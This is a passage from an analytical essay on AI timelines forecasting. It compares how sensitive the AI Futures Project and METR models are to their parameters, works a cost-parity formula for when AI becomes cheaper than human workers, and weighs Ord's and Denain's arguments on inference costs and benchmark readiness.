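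The AI Futures Project avoids this by estimating how quickly AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments. In 38% of its December 2025 simulations, improvement in that skill alone was enough to make each doubling faster than the one before. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before. This estimate is also uncertain, because it is based on how quickly AI has moved through the range of human ability on other tasks.

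Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median of six orders of magnitude of software progress in the first year after AI automates AI research. That equals about 13 years of progress at 3x a year, or 6 years at 10x. The same forecast therefore implies about twice as large a speed-up if the historical rate was 3x than if it was 10x.

### Whether other assumptions matter more

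Some forecasters' results suggest that the efficiency rate hardly matters. In METR's sensitivity analysis, the date of 99% automation is most sensitive to β and 1/v. The median reaches 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6, meaning that going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain in effective compute. A β of 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median of 2034.

The AI Futures Project's revisions support the same conclusion. Its December 2025 model predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. The group attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from partly automated research, in part because the old model ignored diminishing returns. Slower growth in staff and compute, including compute for experiments, added about one year, and updated estimates for other parameters added about another.

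The shape of the time-horizon trend can matter even more. Assuming that the horizon grows exponentially, rather than faster than exponentially, moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, exponential growth gave 2030. Kwa reports that changing one parameter of this curve can move the AI Futures Project's date from 2028 to 2049. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Together with other changes, this brought their median dates forward by about a year and a half.

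The objection therefore holds for models that start from a measured trend, as long as compute keeps growing. It is weaker when compute growth slows, and it fails for estimates of a software-driven acceleration, where the historical rate is raised to a power. Benchmark choice also affects the most important parameters. An analyst who estimates β from past efficiency gains will get a different value from mathematics than from word prediction. Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two key uncertainties in timelines.

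### When an AI becomes cheaper than a worker

Suppose an AI can do a task, but at k times what a person charges. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year and wages stay the same, the two are equal after

t = ln k / ln r

years. For a task that starts at 100 times the human cost, the "constant rate" column below gives the wait.

| Yearly fall in cost | Estimate it is close to | Years to parity, constant rate | Years to parity, rate slows with age |
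|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x | Zhu's index of the whole market | 8.7 | 22 |
| 3x | Gundlach and colleagues' figure for algorithmic progress | 4.2 | 9.9 |
| 5x | Gundlach and colleagues, best deals on GPQA Diamond | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| 13x | Epoch AI's 2026 average | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 50x | Epoch AI's 2025 median | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The last column allows for prices falling more slowly as a capability ages. Each decline starts at the listed rate, then the log rate falls linearly to 36% of its starting value over two years, as in Epoch AI's 2026 data, and stays there. With a starting rate of 13x a year, the cost falls 33-fold in the first two years. Closing the remaining threefold gap takes another 1.2 years, because the cost is then falling only 2.5x a year.

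That column is too pessimistic for the faster rates because they already average old and new thresholds. Starting from the 75x that Epoch AI measured for thresholds that models have just reached, the slowing path gives parity in 1.4 years. For a newly reached capability that resembles the benchmarks, 1.4 to 3 years is a reasonable range. The 1.7x rate describes the average of all models on sale, but a company replacing a worker would pick the cheapest model that can do the job.

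The forecast is least reliable after the second year, when the calculation assumes that the decline in cost stops slowing. If a decline that began at 13x per year kept slowing along the same line, it would stop after 3.1 years with the cost only 54 times lower, and a task that started at 100 times the human cost would never match it.

The time AI takes to reach cost parity with humans also depends on the starting gap. At a constant rate of decline, a task that starts at 100 times the human cost takes twice as long to reach parity as one that starts at 10 times, and a task that starts at 1,000 times takes three times as long. An error in the starting cost therefore adds or subtracts time, while an error in the rate multiplies the whole wait.

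### Ord and Denain on the cost of using models

Ord has argued that recent AI gains came largely from models using more compute on each task. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* attributes 28 of the 34 points gained on MATH level 5 to longer reasoning and finds a similar but weaker pattern on GPQA Diamond. Ord's later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), concludes that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on extra training compute and that this "lengthens timelines".

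Much of the evidence for that conclusion comes from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, using 100 times more compute per question raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. Using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At half the gain for the same increase in compute, training would need 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more compute per question.

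Buyers pay for longer reasoning at every use. Ord extends this point to agents in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, which criticizes METR's graphs for showing how long a task AI can do but not what the work costs. If costs grow faster than task lengths, the newest agents become less competitive with people even as they become more capable.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that these costs may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level falls by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. The main example is the FrontierMath comparison, in which GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score with about 5 million output tokens instead of 43 million, and the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or 5x a year. Denain imagines that an AI first replicates the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. Two years later, the same task would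 cost $500 if the cost fell 10x a year, or $2,000 if it fell 5x a year.

Denain also doubts the 10,000x figure. OpenAI's chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and in a study of reinforcement learning at much smaller scale, changing the algorithm more than doubled the slope.

Each side's benchmarks favour its conclusion. Contest mathematics rewards long chains of reasoning, so these will account for a large share of the progress measured on AIME or MATH. The METR comparison used models that were state of the art at release, so it measured the price of each capability when it was new and most expensive. Denain's example compares a small model at high reasoning effort with a larger one at low effort. It also comes from mathematics, but from a test so hard that a stronger model can save an enormous number of tokens. There would be far fewer tokens to save on a test of recall,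 where the older model already answers briefly.

Denain concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate how quickly AI capability gets cheaper, because distilled models do unusually well on them, and that very small models may never be able to do general agent work. Denain also calls Epoch AI's 2025 price study poor evidence on this question, partly because contamination could easily affect it.

In the parity formula, Ord's evidence is mostly about k, the cost when a capability first appears, and Denain's is about r, the rate at which that cost falls each year, so both can be right. If heavier reasoning means the next capability first appears at 100 times the human cost instead of 10, it reaches parity 1.4 years later with costs falling 5x a year, or one year later with costs falling 10x a year.

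Measuring k correctly means comparing the AI's cost with a person's cost for the same work, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against Ord. If an agent spends $5 on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor spends $20 on a task that takes a person four hours, both cost the same per hour of human work, so the larger bill doesn't show that AI has become less competitive. If the successor spends $80 on the four-hour task, it costs four times as much per hour of human work.

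Total spending cannot settle the dispute. Fortune (2026) reports that spending on language models has doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023. The economist Torsten Slok attributes this to companies running more agents as tokens get cheaper. In that case, spending would rise even if every task became cheaper.

### Benchmarks and readiness for real work

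Critics of short timelines argue that a benchmark score is weak evidence that a company can hand a job over to AI. Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum quantify this argument. *Agent Economics* starts from Ord's finding that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task, so an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a four-hour task about 6% of the time. The post concludes that the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is the only parameter that matters much.

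At the doubling times of 4 to 7 months in these forecasts, longer time horizons cut the cost of long tasks faster than falling prices do. With a half-life of one hour, an eight-hour task succeeds once in 256 attempts. Doubling the half-life to two hours raises that to once in 16, which cuts the expected cost 16-fold. Prices falling 13x a year would take 13 months to save as much, and prices falling 1.7x a year would take more than five years. For short tasks that already succeed most of the time, more reliability saves little, and falling prices matter more.

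The follow-up post, *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, uses a gentler failure curve and finds that human checking, rather than compute, is the main cost of complex tasks. If checking takes half as long as doing the job, the AI's own cost has to fall to half the human cost, which delays parity by only three months at a 13x annual decline. But if checking takes as long as doing the job, the AI never becomes cheaper, however fast its own cost falls.

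Coding uplift measures readiness more directly than a benchmark does, but estimates of it vary widely. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found 1.04x to 1.2x. METR thinks that is too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4x, which the forecasters suspect is an overestimate. With a 5-month doubling time and a 20x requirement, their formula gives 44 months to the Automated Coder if the present uplift is 1.04x, 33 months if it is 1.2x, and 13 months if it is 4x.

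If staff always overestimated the gain by a factor of three, the true uplift would be 2x rather than 4x, and the forecast would lengthen by only 8 months. The doubling time would not change, because a constant factor cancels out of a growth rate. Exaggeration that grows over time would distort the forecast much more, because it makes the doubling time look too short.

The forecasters' review of *AI 2027* gives the critics some support. They estimate that AI has progressed at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace overall. But uplift has lagged well behind the other measures, partly because they now think AI was helping engineers less at the start than they had assumed.
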